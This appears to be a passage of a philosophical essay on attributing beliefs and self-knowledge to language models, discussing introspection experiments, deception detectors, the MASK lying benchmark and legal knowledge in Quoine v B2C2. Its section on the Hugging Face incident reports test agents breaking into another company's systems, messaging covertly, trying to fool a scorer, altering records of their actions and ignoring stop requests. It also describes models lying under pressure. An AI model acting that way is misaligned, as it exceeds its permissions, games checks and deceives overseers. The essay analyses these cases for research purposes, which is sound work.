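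Byrne describes Crispin Wright's 1989 account of intention as a first-personal version of the judgement-dependent view, in which the ideal interpreter is the subject herself. Roughly, she intends to do something if and only if she would judge, in suitable conditions, that she intends to do it. Her judgement then helps to determine her intention rather than just detecting it. The account has to specify these conditions without simply defining them as the ones in which she would be right. Byrne notes that Holton criticised the account in 1993 and that Divers and Miller replied to Holton the following year.

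It would be hard to specify suitable conditions for a language model. *AuditBench* trained models not to admit to their hidden behaviours. If every reply about an intention counted as a judgement, a developer could remove an intention just by training the model to deny it. Wright's account concerns what a subject judges, so a defender could say that a trained denial isn't a judgement. But then we would need a way to distinguish the model's judgements from its other replies, which is as hard as finding out what it believes.

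### Sunburn and Swampman

Davidson argues in "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987) that externalism is compatible with first-person authority. Externalism seems to threaten this authority because, if the meaning of "water" depends on chemistry that a speaker has never learned, she apparently doesn't know what she means or believes. Davidson replies that a speaker on Earth and her twin on Twin Earth both answer correctly when asked what they believe. Each says "I believe this is water", and whatever determines what she means by "water" also determines what she means by it in this answer.

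Davidson thinks the threat comes from picturing a belief as an object that the mind has to inspect. On that picture, a person could miss something about the object and so not know which belief she had. He denies that there are any such objects. He compares a belief to sunburn, which is a condition of the skin but counts as sunburn only because the sun caused it.

According to *Self-Knowledge Failures and First Person Authority*, this requires only that the speaker be able to quote her own words, state "if and only if" sentences about them, and think of her thoughts as her own. A language model can easily do the first two, but so could a program that copied sentences into the template "'…' is true if and only if …" without knowing what they mean. The template expresses knowledge only if the speaker already means something by the sentence.

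Davidson thinks whether a speaker means anything depends on the speaker's history. He imagines that lightning destroys his body and, by chance, turns a dead tree in a swamp into an exact physical copy of him. This Swampman goes to Davidson's house, greets his friends and seems to write articles on radical interpretation. Nobody notices a difference, but Davidson denies that Swampman means anything by "house", because it never learned the word. In a footnote, he says an artificial object could still think, and that Swampman just needs time to acquire the right sort of history.

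A language model has a history of learning, since it was trained on texts by people who lived in houses. But a text-only model has had no direct contact with the world, so Davidson would still doubt that it means anything by "house", as he did about the computer in Turing's test. This doubt applies to everything the model says, including what it says about itself.

### Whether the presumption applies to a model

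If an interpreter can make sense of the assistant's words, Davidson's claim about meaning applies to the assistant as much as to a person, because the claim depends on how interpretation works and not on what the speaker is made of. For example, if the assistant regularly used "capital" for a country's best-known city, it would mean "best-known city" by the word.

The presumption doesn't extend to definitions. Davidson admits that he long thought only calcium deposits could cause arthritis, so he would have defined the word wrongly. An assistant might use "capital" for a country's best-known city and still give the dictionary definition when asked, because it learned the definition from many texts. The interpreter should then rely more on how the assistant uses the word than on the definition it gives.

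Davidson's argument also assumes that the speaker and the listener both know which sentences the speaker holds true. He says that speakers must have a special authority about this too, but he doesn't explain that authority. In the Canberra example, the main doubt is whether the speaker has this knowledge, so the argument gives us little reason to accept the assistant's word if it says "Sydney" and adds "I really do believe that".

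It is also doubtful that a model's words about itself are connected to its attitudes in the right way. The texts that taught it to write "I believe" were mostly about the minds of the people who wrote them, and nobody could have written about the model's beliefs before it existed. Developers may then have trained it on sample replies that describe what an assistant is like. If those replies said "I have no beliefs", the model would say so whether or not it had any. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) says that people currently presume that models' answers about their own suffering or desires are an artefact of the training data.

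The presumption is most plausible for remarks like "I think Canberra is the capital", because they mean little more than "Canberra is the capital" and the training texts did contain information about Canberra. It is least plausible for remarks about motives, such as "I was only trying to be agreeable".

That last remark is also in the past tense, and Davidson claims no special authority for such remarks. The assistant can reread the conversation, as anyone else could. Within the same conversation, it can also use activations from earlier words, which a reader of the transcript doesn't have. Experiments are needed to determine whether models use those activations when they describe themselves.

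### Accuracy, advantage and cause

Experiments on a model's self-reports can establish three different things: that a report is accurate, that it is more accurate than an outsider's, or that the reported state caused it, so that a different state would have led to a different report.

Any one of these can occur without the others. Binder and colleagues point out that when GPT-4o says "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI", it is probably repeating its training data or its prompt. The statement is accurate, but another model with the same information could identify GPT-4o just as reliably. A model might also describe itself more accurately than an outsider does merely because, for example, it has read a system prompt that the outsider hasn't. A patient's fever may cause him to say that he feels hot, but a doctor with a thermometer can report his temperature more accurately.

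### Predicting one's own answers

Binder and colleagues tested whether a model has an advantage over outsiders in predicting its own answers. They asked a model to suppose that it had received a certain prompt and to state some property of the answer it would give. For example, a model that would complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji" should say "u" when asked for the second character of its answer. They asked for a property because a model asked for the whole answer could ignore the hypothetical question and just respond to the prompt. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

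At first, models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on kinds of prompt that weren't in this training. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent.

To compare this with an outsider's accuracy, they trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour.

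| What the models had to predict | Accuracy of the model itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of Llama 3.1 70B's answers | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| Properties of GPT-4o's answers | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| Whether hints or follow-up questions would sway Llama 3.1 70B | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) |

In the first two rows, each model predicts itself better than the other model does, so the difference can't be due to one model being generally more capable. More training data didn't remove the difference. GPT-4o stopped improving at predicting Llama after about 10,000 examples and never got above 35.2 per cent.

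The models also became better at predicting the proportions of their different answers, even though the training examples gave only the most likely answer. Suppose that a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60 per cent of the time, "bear" 30 per cent and "bat" 10 per cent. It should then predict that the second character will be "a" 70 per cent of the time. In a task about sequences of animals, training Llama to predict itself reduced the average gap between predicted and actual proportions from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points. Training on another model's behaviour reduced it only to 21.3.

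In another experiment, Binder and colleagues took the version of GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and changed its behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave it no new examples of self-prediction. Where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new answers 35.4 per cent of the time and the old ones 21.7 per cent.

"Looking Inward: Language Models Can Learn About Themselves by Introspection" suggests that a model predicts a property of its own answer by simulating the answer internally and then working out the property. This would explain why models did no better than guessing the most common answer when the imagined response was long, such as when they had to predict the main character's name in a story they would write. People may do something similar. Someone who is asked whether she believes it will rain usually thinks about the weather,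 not about herself.

The third row of the table matters most for the Canberra example. Llama could predict fairly well whether a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would make it change its answer, but GPT-4o predicted this slightly better. On this evidence, a user who wants to know whether an assistant will change its answer when challenged might as well ask another model that has studied its behaviour.

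These results come from models that developers have since replaced. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks have no practical use, because anyone who wants to know how a model would answer can just run it.

### Comparing a model with its near-duplicates

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways. A model might be better at predicting its own answers simply because it resembles itself more than it resembles any other model. A fairer outsider would be a nearly identical model, such as one trained the same way from different random starting values.

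They studied 21 open models and compared what each model said about language with the probabilities it gave to sentences. For a pair such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps", the direct measure of the model's preference was

ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

where P(S₁) and P(S₂) are the probabilities that the model gives to the two sentences. Song and colleagues also asked the model which sentence was better, or whether each was acceptable, and used the probabilities of its possible answers to calculate a second measure, ΔMeta. When the model had to choose between "1" and "2", they averaged the results for both orders of the sentences. If a model always gave "1" a probability of 0.8, whichever sentence came first, the two results would cancel and ΔMeta would be 0.

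They then calculated how closely each model's ΔMeta matched its own ΔDirect and that of every other model. If a model can introspect, its ΔMeta should match its own ΔDirect more closely than we would expect from its similarity to the other models. They used 294 pairs of sentences, leaving out pairs on which nearly all the models agreed.

The models judged grammar well in both ways, but the two measures agreed only weakly. Even within a single model, the correlation between them never exceeded 0.25, where 1 is a perfect match. A model's statements predicted similar models better than dissimilar ones, but had no extra advantage in predicting the model itself. The result was the same when the models chose the better continuation of a text. Some of these texts were made of random words, so there was no correct answer that could lead the models to agree.

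Song and colleagues' result weakens the evidence for special access, since *Looking Inward* didn't compare a trained model with a near-duplicate. It doesn't contradict the finding that models can learn to predict themselves, because Song and colleagues didn't train their models to do this. Binder and colleagues' models also did poorly before training.

The test is limited because models that differed only in their starting numbers gave such similar probabilities that one had little room to predict itself better than its near-duplicate. Song and colleagues also accept that larger or closed models might be better at predicting themselves.

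Neither experiment involved asking models about their beliefs. Davidson never claims that people have authority about the second letter of the next word they will say, or about how likely they are to utter a given sentence. He also would not give up first-person authority just because an outsider's reports predicted a person's behaviour equally well. Anything Swampman said about its own future behaviour would apply equally well to Davidson in the same situation, though Davidson thinks Swampman means nothing by what it says.

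### Noticing an altered activation

Researchers can test whether a state causes a report by creating the state themselves. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which Jack Lindsey inserted concepts into models' activations to see whether the models would recognise the insertion. One way to obtain a concept is to record the activations for a word, such as "bread", and subtract the average activations for many other words. The researcher adds the result to the model's activations while it reads an unrelated text, then asks the model whether it notices anything.

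Such an experiment needs a false-alarm rate, which is how often the model says yes when nobody has inserted anything. Suppose it says yes in 60 of 100 runs with an insertion and in 5 of 100 runs without one. The difference could mean that the model detects the insertion, or that the insertion makes it more likely to say yes to any question. The researcher can check by asking, during the same insertion, whether Australia is larger than Asia. If the model now says yes to that in 55 of 100 runs, its answers about the insertion are poor evidence that it noticed. Rubin and colleagues cite Hahami and colleagues' finding that insertions bias models towards "yes" in this way.

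Hahami and colleagues asked models to locate a change in their activations. Rubin and colleagues used a version with nine short numbered sentences. They altered the model's activations for one sentence without changing the text, then asked the model to identify that sentence. Guessing would be right 11.1 per cent of the time. They also trained a probe to identify the sentence from the model's activations, so they could compare the model with an external method that had access to its internals.

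The main tests used saved copies of OLMo 3 32B, an open model, from different stages of its training. The change added to the model's activations was four times as long as a typical activation.

| Stage of training | Probe's accuracy | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens of pretraining | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| The released model, before any post-training | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The released model usually gave the right answer, and developers hadn't yet trained it to play an assistant or describe itself. Rubin and colleagues chose which sentence to alter, so when the model's answers followed their choice, the alteration must have caused them. This is good evidence of a causal connection, even though the probe did better than the model. (The probe had 288 labelled examples to learn from, and the model had none.)

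The ability was fragile, however. When the researchers made an equally strong change at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the model's accuracy fell from 89.6 to 37.7 per cent. They had also chosen the setting in the table after trying many others, partly because the model did best there.

The task may also be easier than it sounds. In a network whose weights were still random, a probe could locate the altered sentence 37.2 per cent of the time, compared with 11.3 per cent in a control with shuffled labels. In other random networks, a probe could still read the trace of a stronger change 256 tokens after the list of sentences, with 21.5 per cent accuracy against 10.9 per cent when there was no change. A large disturbance therefore leaves easily readable traces throughout a network, and a model could learn to report them without being able to report much else about itself. Rubin and colleagues conclude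 that success at this task is limited evidence for introspection, though it doesn't rule it out. They haven't shown that the model uses the same traces as the probe.

Other work they cite raises similar doubts. Singh and colleagues found that a model can solve some introspection tasks by using cues in the text or by noticing that something is unusual. Tang and colleagues found that an accurate report may rely on a signal that only accompanies the one the model is supposed to report. In a later paper than the one on libraries and librarians, Lederman and Mahowald found that models can detect a disturbance without reliably identifying its content. This is a serious limitation if the aim is to learn what a model believes, because an assistant that could detect only that something had changed in its activations could not help us decide whether it believed the answer was Canberra or Sydney.

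### What first-person authority requires

If a language model's authority about itself came from inner observation, its reports would have to depend on the states they described, as a thermometer's reading depends on the temperature. Experiments that alter the model's activations would be the most relevant because they test that dependence. The model would also need better access to its states than outsiders have, but in Rubin and colleagues' experiment the probe had better access than the model did.

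For Davidson, most of what a speaker sincerely says about her own beliefs must be true, but it doesn't have to be more accurate than the best outsider's account, since he allows other people's evidence to overrule her. She doesn't need inner perception or any other mechanism that detects her beliefs, but she does have to be sincere, which means that what she says about her beliefs has to come from what she actually believes. So the question of what causes her reports matters for Davidson too.

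The studies of self-prediction and altered activations did not test whether models ascribe beliefs to themselves accurately. The closest evidence comes from Smolin and Wilder, who found that a capable model's stated probabilities predict its decisions. A model's statement that a patient has a 12 per cent chance of kidney disease is about the patient, but it also expresses a degree of belief, much as a person's "I think it's unlikely" does.

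The engineer with the Canberra assistant's weights could test this more directly. She can alter the state that her probe detects, repeat the questions about the parliament and the ambassador, and ask in a separate copy of the conversation what the assistant believes the capital is. As a control, she can make an equally large change to an unrelated state. If all three answers change, and the control does not change them, the assistant's report about its belief depends on the same state as its other answers. If the assistant sends the ambassador to Sydney but still says "I believe the capital is Canberra", the report probably comes from something else, such as a habit learned in training.

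She should run the test both with and without a user who insists on Sydney. An assistant may report its beliefs accurately when nobody is pressing it and still say "I believe it's Sydney" to please a user. The presumption would then hold for the first report but not the second, even though the assistant said "I believe" in both.

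## Attributing beliefs for safety and product decisions

An assistant that says "I believe it's Sydney" may be reporting a belief or pleasing a user, and the company that runs it may have to act before anyone knows which. The company's safety and product teams can read the same replies and make different decisions. A team's purpose can determine how much evidence it needs before acting on an attribution, and which of the model's states the team calls a "belief". These explanations are simpler than saying that the assistant has a belief for one team and lacks it for the other. Belief is interest-relative only if the purpose also helps make the attribution true.

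### How much evidence to act on

Suppose the safety team suspects that the assistant knows the capital is Canberra and deliberately misleads users who say otherwise. Let p be the probability that this is right. If the team acts and the suspicion is wrong, the false alarm costs F. If the team does nothing and the suspicion is right, the miss costs M. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p)F and the expected cost of doing nothing is pM, so the team should act when

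p > F/(F + M)

An unnecessary investigation might do 1 unit of harm (F = 1) and a missed problem 20 (M = 20), because a model that misleads people about capitals may also mislead them about something more serious. The threshold, F/(F + M), is then 1/21, or about 0.05. The product team is deciding whether to warn users that the assistant doesn't believe what it is telling them. A mistaken warning would drive customers away (F = 4) and a missing one would do little harm (M = 1), so the team's threshold is 0.8.

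If both teams think that p is 0.3, the safety team should investigate and the product team should not add the warning. Their decisions differ only because they assign different losses to mistakes. One team can also have different thresholds for different actions. If delaying the assistant's release would mean a loss of 30 and a miss still means a loss of 20, the threshold for a delay is 0.6, so the safety team should investigate without delaying the release.

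Someone still has to estimate p. Suppose that 2 per cent of such assistants deliberately mislead users, and that a detector raises an alarm for 80 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the others. After an alarm,

p = (0.02 × 0.8)/(0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 0.14

which is enough to justify an investigation. If the detector raised an alarm for 80 per cent of the others too, p would stay at 0.02 and the team should ignore the alarm.

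Researchers have to test a deception detector on models they already know to be deceptive or honest to find out how often it is wrong. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argue that researchers don't yet have the examples they need. They think a developer needs evidence that a detector works before taking costly steps based on its results, such as pausing deployment or even investigating further.

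### Which state to call a belief

Chalmers distinguishes explaining an AI system to theorists from explaining it to people who use it or are affected by its decisions. A researcher may want to know how a language model encodes what it has learned, while a patient wants to know, in nontechnical terms, why a system diagnosed her with a disease. This distinction fits his pluralism, which accepts explanations in terms of algorithms and explanations in terms of attitudes.

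Suppose an assistant says "Canberra" in nearly every neutral conversation when asked for Australia's capital. In one conversation, a traveller insists that the capital is Sydney, and the assistant then relies on that when it plans a journey and fills in a form. A researcher studying what the model learned in training might use "belief" for its lasting tendency to say "Canberra", while the traveller might use the word for whatever the assistant is relying on now. The researcher can correctly say that the assistant believes the capital is Canberra, and the traveller can correctly say that it believes the capital is Sydney. Their purposes determine which of these facts about the assistant they report, but don't change either fact.

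How precisely someone needs to describe a belief can also depend on their purpose. Smith and colleagues give the example of a person who arrives at the office and says he left his keycard at home. He might believe that it is on the bed, in a coat pocket or just on some flat surface, and there may be no fact about which of these he believes. A receptionist only needs to know that he doesn't have the card. Someone searching the house would like more detail, but wanting it doesn't make the man's belief more detailed.

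Given their purpose, Smith and colleagues concentrate on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. They compare three kinds of deceiver. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape. A dog that whines to go out, and then plays in the garden, may only have learned that whining opens the door. A poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to think. A developer can measure an assistant's habit of flattering users and train it away, but an assistant that deceived like the poker player might interfere with the measurement. The difference therefore matters to a safety team, although it may not matter to a user the assistant has misled.

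A team can go wrong by measuring one state and drawing a conclusion about another. If the safety team finds that the assistant has a lasting disposition to say "Canberra", the team can't conclude from that alone that the assistant knew "Sydney" was false when it gave that answer.

### Whether a purpose can make an attribution true

Lederman and Mahowald's criteria leave open how to weigh an explanation's accuracy against its tractability. A team looking for rare acts of sabotage may care most about accuracy, while a team answering customers' complaints may want an explanation it can apply quickly. If each team's purpose sets the weights, and a system believes whatever the best explanation attributes to it, the same assistant could have a belief for one team and lack it for the other.

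Not every purpose can help determine whether an attribution is true. Suppose the company buys insurance that reduces M, the cost of a miss, from 20 to 1. The safety team's threshold for investigating rises from about 0.05 to 0.5, so if p is 0.3, the team should stop investigating. But the insurance changes nothing about the assistant, so it can't change whether the assistant knows what the capital is. The formula also treats p as the probability that the attribution is true and F as the cost of acting if it is false. If F and M helped determine whether the attribution was true, the team couldn't estimate p without first knowing the costs of its own mistakes.

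A defender could reply that only explanatory purposes count, such as accuracy or ease of use, and that financial ones don't. This version is harder to refute, but the company can still test explanations that predict different behaviour. A best-theory interpretationist can treat any remaining tie as indeterminacy and let each team use the explanation it finds more convenient. Neither case requires truth to be relative to a purpose.

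### How the MASK benchmark identifies a belief

Safety evaluators have to decide what a model believes before they can say that it lied. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, intending someone to accept it. It defines a model's belief as the answer the model gives to a factual question when it isn't under pressure to lie, provided that answer is consistent with its answers to related questions.

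The benchmark has 1,500 examples, of which 1,000 are public. Each concerns a claim with a definite answer, such as what the US poverty rate was in 2020 (11.4 per cent). The procedure is as follows:

1. The evaluator gives the model a "pressure prompt", which describes a situation where a false statement would serve some aim, and records what the model says.
2. The evaluator asks about the same claim three times in neutral terms. If it is a yes-or-no claim, the evaluator also asks two indirect questions.
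3. Another language model, acting as a judge, works out which answer each reply gives. A reply such as "some people say" doesn't count as an answer.
4. If the neutral answers are consistent, the evaluator treats them as the model's belief. Otherwise, the evaluator records that the model has no belief about the claim.
5. A program compares the belief with the statement made under pressure and records a lie if they differ.

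Ren and colleagues choose situations, such as a press statement, in which a falsehood could plausibly deceive somebody, but they don't check whether the model intends to mislead anyone. They also leave out prompts that claim to offer new evidence, since these might change what the model believes. For the same reason, the benchmark would have to leave out the 450 Canberra conversations in which the user gave a reason for thinking Sydney was the capital. The 50 in which the user only repeated the claim would suit it better.

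They tested 30 models, and none of those whose results they show was clearly honest in more than 46 per cent of cases. Grok 2 lied in 63.0 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6 per cent. Developers have since replaced these models. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60).

The honesty score is the proportion of examples in which the model does not lie, so it also rises when a model evades the question or has no consistent belief. If a model answered the neutral questions at random, this procedure would often attribute no belief to it, so it would have few chances to lie. Ren and colleagues avoid this problem by separately reporting how often each model is clearly honest.

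The researchers checked the procedure by labelling the replies to 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automatic ones 86.4 per cent of the time. This shows that the judge usually reads the replies correctly, but not that the neutral answers express beliefs. To test that more directly, they asked GPT-4o about its earlier statements in a way designed to remove the pressure, and its reports of whether it had lied agreed with the benchmark in 83.6 per cent of cases. But a model may also report a lie because the follow-up question suggests that it should.

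### When a contradiction may not be a lie

Smith and colleagues accept Dennett's approach to belief, so they don't object to attributing beliefs to models. But they argue that a model can contradict its neutral answers for reasons other than wanting to deceive.

A model that says something false may be playing a role. In one MASK example, the prompt gives the model the role of a secret service agent guarding classified documents, along with ways to explain away a security breach. The President then asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. If it was writing fiction, the false assurance was a character's line and not a lie to the reader.

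*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that in this type of example the facts are in the prompt, so the benchmark does not use neutral questions to find out what the model believes. Evaluators therefore have to assume that the model believes the story it has read. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would be likely to encounter such prompts in real use. The larger and newer models rated most types of MASK prompt as much less plausible than real users' prompts. When asked who would write a MASK prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro often named an AI safety researcher or an AI engineer. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not consider whether a prompt is realistic until asked.

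A prompt may also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They conclude that the plain statement may have changed Gemini's belief about which model it was. An evaluator who compared "I am Qwen" with Gemini's usual answer would record a lie, though Gemini may have believed it was Qwen at the time.

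The third difficulty is that nobody knows what the models want. An interpreter can often infer an animal's beliefs from what it does, because animals usually want to eat, escape, fight or mate, but there is no similar list for language models. In a conversation, the model's only actions are its statements, so the interpreter can't check what it says against what it does.

Smith and colleagues illustrate this with a prompt that asks a multiple-choice question, requests a single letter as the answer, and says that the right letter would help the user make a biological weapon. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to obstruct the user. If it had wanted to deceive the user, it would have had no reason to explain. It may have been trying both to refuse and to follow the instruction. Smith and colleagues also consider the possibility that it wanted to deceive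 the user but couldn't stop itself from adding the explanation.

Ren and colleagues measured one relevant desire by asking models to choose between outcomes such as returning a lost wallet and falsifying a financial report. Models with a stronger preference for honest outcomes lied less often. This helps explain why some models lie more than others, but not why a model made a particular false statement.

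Smith and colleagues assess five ways around these difficulties.

| Workaround | Advantage | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Look for statements the model believes to be false, whatever its intention | Such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception | Evaluators still need to know what the model believes and whether it is playing a role |
| Read the reasoning the model writes before it answers | A stated plan to deceive is usually clear evidence | A model may deceive without writing down a plan |
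| Train a chosen belief into the model | Evaluators know which belief they meant to create | They still have to check that the model has it |
| Study models doing real tasks | Actions can reveal beliefs | There are more possible explanations of what a model did |
| Develop a detector on simple cases and hope it works on strategic deception | This kind of generalisation has worked elsewhere in machine learning | Testing it requires clear cases of strategic deception |

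MASK's results still have uses despite these criticisms. A company that uses a model to write press statements needs to know how often the model will write something false under pressure, because readers are misled even if the model thought the task was fiction. A safety team that wants to know whether the model is trying to deceive its developers needs stronger evidence than MASK provides. Smith and colleagues also recognise that Ren and colleagues designed the benchmark to measure a general tendency, not to identify single cases of deception.

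### Interpreting the Hugging Face agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which an agent has to obtain a secret string called a flag. Most were instances of an unreleased research model, and the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol. They had found a way to exchange messages, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart.

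On 26 August, OpenAI published a summary and a full report. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, gives a separate account of how the agents had behaved. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR and Ryan Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, and less to steal answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) instead calls the agents' attempts to look up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions.

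| Interpreter | Evidence | Motive emphasised |
|---|---|---|
| Wijk and colleagues | About 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from their message board | Learning how the scorer worked |
| OpenAI | Test runs and earlier training runs, including automated reviews of millions of runs | Finding solutions online |

The two accounts are closer than the table suggests. OpenAI also found that many agents were still attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the correct flag, because they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained it as well as whether it was right. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this. An interpreter can explain why agents with the right answer kept looking for a way to pass by attributing to them this false belief and a desire to pass, but not by attributing a desire to find the answer.

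Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the motives of 100 of OpenAI's agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The classifiers found that 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 were interested in solutions or in records of other attempts, and 21 wanted to help other agents. They judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60 per cent, and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check these classifications carefully, and they note that the two motives were often hard to tell apart, because an agent might want records of other attempts for reasons other than finding a solution.

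This evidence favours Wijk and colleagues' view of what the agents wanted at the time, particularly as many of the agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible. OpenAI was better placed to explain where the behaviour came from, since Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to investigate how it arose in training. OpenAI reviewed training runs and found that agents had increasingly cheated and tampered with their surroundings, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it.

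The purpose of an investigation may also affect which motive it emphasises. OpenAI uses "reward hacking" for any unintended way of getting a reward, which covers both stealing answers and fooling a scorer. A company trying to train this behaviour away may not need to separate the two, but someone designing the next test does, because hiding the answers wouldn't stop an agent that wanted to know how the scorer worked. Both descriptions can be true of the same agents, but each agent can have had only one main motive.

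Neither account is fully independent of the other or of the models under investigation. OpenAI drew on Wijk and colleagues' work for its own report, and could comment on drafts of their report and remove confidential information from it. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, and say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They had six days at OpenAI and far more material than three people could read, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. They didn't catch it lying, but can't rule out that it did.

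An earlier interpretation came from Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's technical account. *Fortune* (2026) reported in July that he thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was exploring what it could do, with some caution. *Fortune* added that the models might not have considered this cheating. The agents' written reasoning counts against that suggestion, since Wijk and colleagues found that agents often recognised they were doing something nobody had intended. Carreira's remark is easier to reconcile with the later evidence, because an agent can know it has no permission and still not want to cause damage. One agent, for example, went on using stolen access but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines.

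Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the others. An interpreter who treats each agent as a separate subject has to attribute something like altruism to those agents, while one who treats the group as the subject can explain much of this behaviour by a single goal of beating the scorer. But OpenAI reports that the agents also interfered with each other and ignored requests to stop, which makes it harder to treat the group as a single believer.

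The incident also bears on Smith and colleagues' search for clear examples of strategic deception. They had thought it quite possible that current models don't deceive strategically while doing ordinary tasks. In Wijk and colleagues' transcripts, at least 20 per cent of the agents expressed a clear interest in altering the record of their actions, and these agents often wrote that they wanted to fool the scorer. This is much better evidence of an intention to deceive than a false answer in a role-play. However, the scorer was automated, and both investigations found little sign that the agents were trying to deceive people.

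### Honesty and accuracy in a product

A developer also has to decide what to require of an assistant's ordinary statements. Ren and colleagues report that Anthropic's 2023 evaluation of its Claude models treated honesty as giving accurate, factual information. According to Smith and colleagues, xAI's 2025 risk management framework uses MASK, which compares a model's statements with its beliefs.

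Tests of accuracy and honesty can give opposite results. An assistant that believed Sydney was the capital of Australia and said so would be honest but inaccurate. If it had the same belief but said "Canberra" because the user wanted to hear that, it would be accurate but dishonest. A traveller would be better off with the second assistant, at least on this occasion. A safety team might worry more about the second assistant, because its statements would depend on what users wanted to hear.

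A company could also require its assistant to say only what a reliable source supports. This rule is easier to check than honesty, since an evaluator can compare the answer with the source without knowing what the assistant believes. But it gives the assistant no guidance when sources disagree, or when the assistant has no source and someone asks how confident it is.

Prompting a model to be honest has a limited effect. Ren and colleagues told two versions of Llama 2 to answer honestly and truthfully, which improved honesty by 12.2 per cent for the smaller model and 8.8 per cent for the larger. Training the models so that their activations resembled those produced by honest prompts gave gains of 6.6 and 13.1 per cent respectively, but neither method stopped the models from lying.

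The prompt and software around a model can matter much more for other behaviour. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to break into other systems during the test could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's normal software and system prompt. Testing a model without them may therefore reveal little about how the product behaves, and a model that behaves well in the product may not do so when another company runs it with different instructions. So the safety team and the product team may need different values of p as well as different thresholds.

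The product team can avoid some of these problems by changing its warning to say only that the assistant often agrees with users who are wrong. The team can then count how often this happens in the finished product without deciding what the assistant believes. The safety team can use the same count to decide whether to retrain the assistant. But to predict whether the assistant would hide this habit during a test, the safety team has to consider what the assistant believes about the test and what it wants from the result.

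## Attributing knowledge to AI systems in court

Courts can't always avoid deciding what an AI system believes, because many legal rules depend on what somebody knew, intended or mistakenly believed. For instance, a seller who lies commits fraud, but one who makes an honest mistake doesn't. When software makes the false statement, a court has to decide whose state of mind the rule refers to.

### The reasonable person

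In contract law, judges usually rely on an imagined interpreter, the reasonable person, who knows the relevant circumstances and judges what the parties' words and conduct meant. Jonathan Mance, a judge in the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), explains that a contract generally depends on what the parties must reasonably be taken to have understood, not on what they actually thought. Someone who signs an order for ten tonnes of oats has agreed to buy ten tonnes, even if he was thinking of one tonne.

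The judgement-dependent view is more plausible for contracts than for beliefs. Byrne objected that a person can have beliefs that no interpreter would detect. An agreement has no such hidden part, because the rule makes secret reservations irrelevant. The reasonable person's verdict can therefore settle what two people agreed.

The doctrine of unilateral mistake is an exception. In Mance's example, a contract allows the seller to deliver new oats, but the seller learns from a paper on the buyer's desk that the buyer thinks it requires old oats. The seller can't insist on delivering new oats, because he knew about the mistake. To apply the doctrine, the court needs to find out what the seller actually knew, but in *Quoine* the seller had left the selling to a computer program.

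### Trades made by algorithms

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and did about 98 per cent of its market-making, which means placing standing offers to buy and sell so that other people can trade. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed these offers, so the program could no longer read prices from other exchanges. Over the next six days the offers ran low. The exchange's software then calculated that two customers who had borrowed the cryptocurrency ether might not be able to repay it, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

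That price came from B2C2, a trading company. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had designed its software to run with little supervision, so the software needed a price to use even when the exchange had no offers. He had set this fallback price at 10 bitcoins for one ether, about 250 times the market rate of 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoins, compared with the roughly 12 it would have received at the market rate.

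Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine replied that the buyers had mistakenly believed they were paying roughly the market price, and that B2C2 knew or should have known this.

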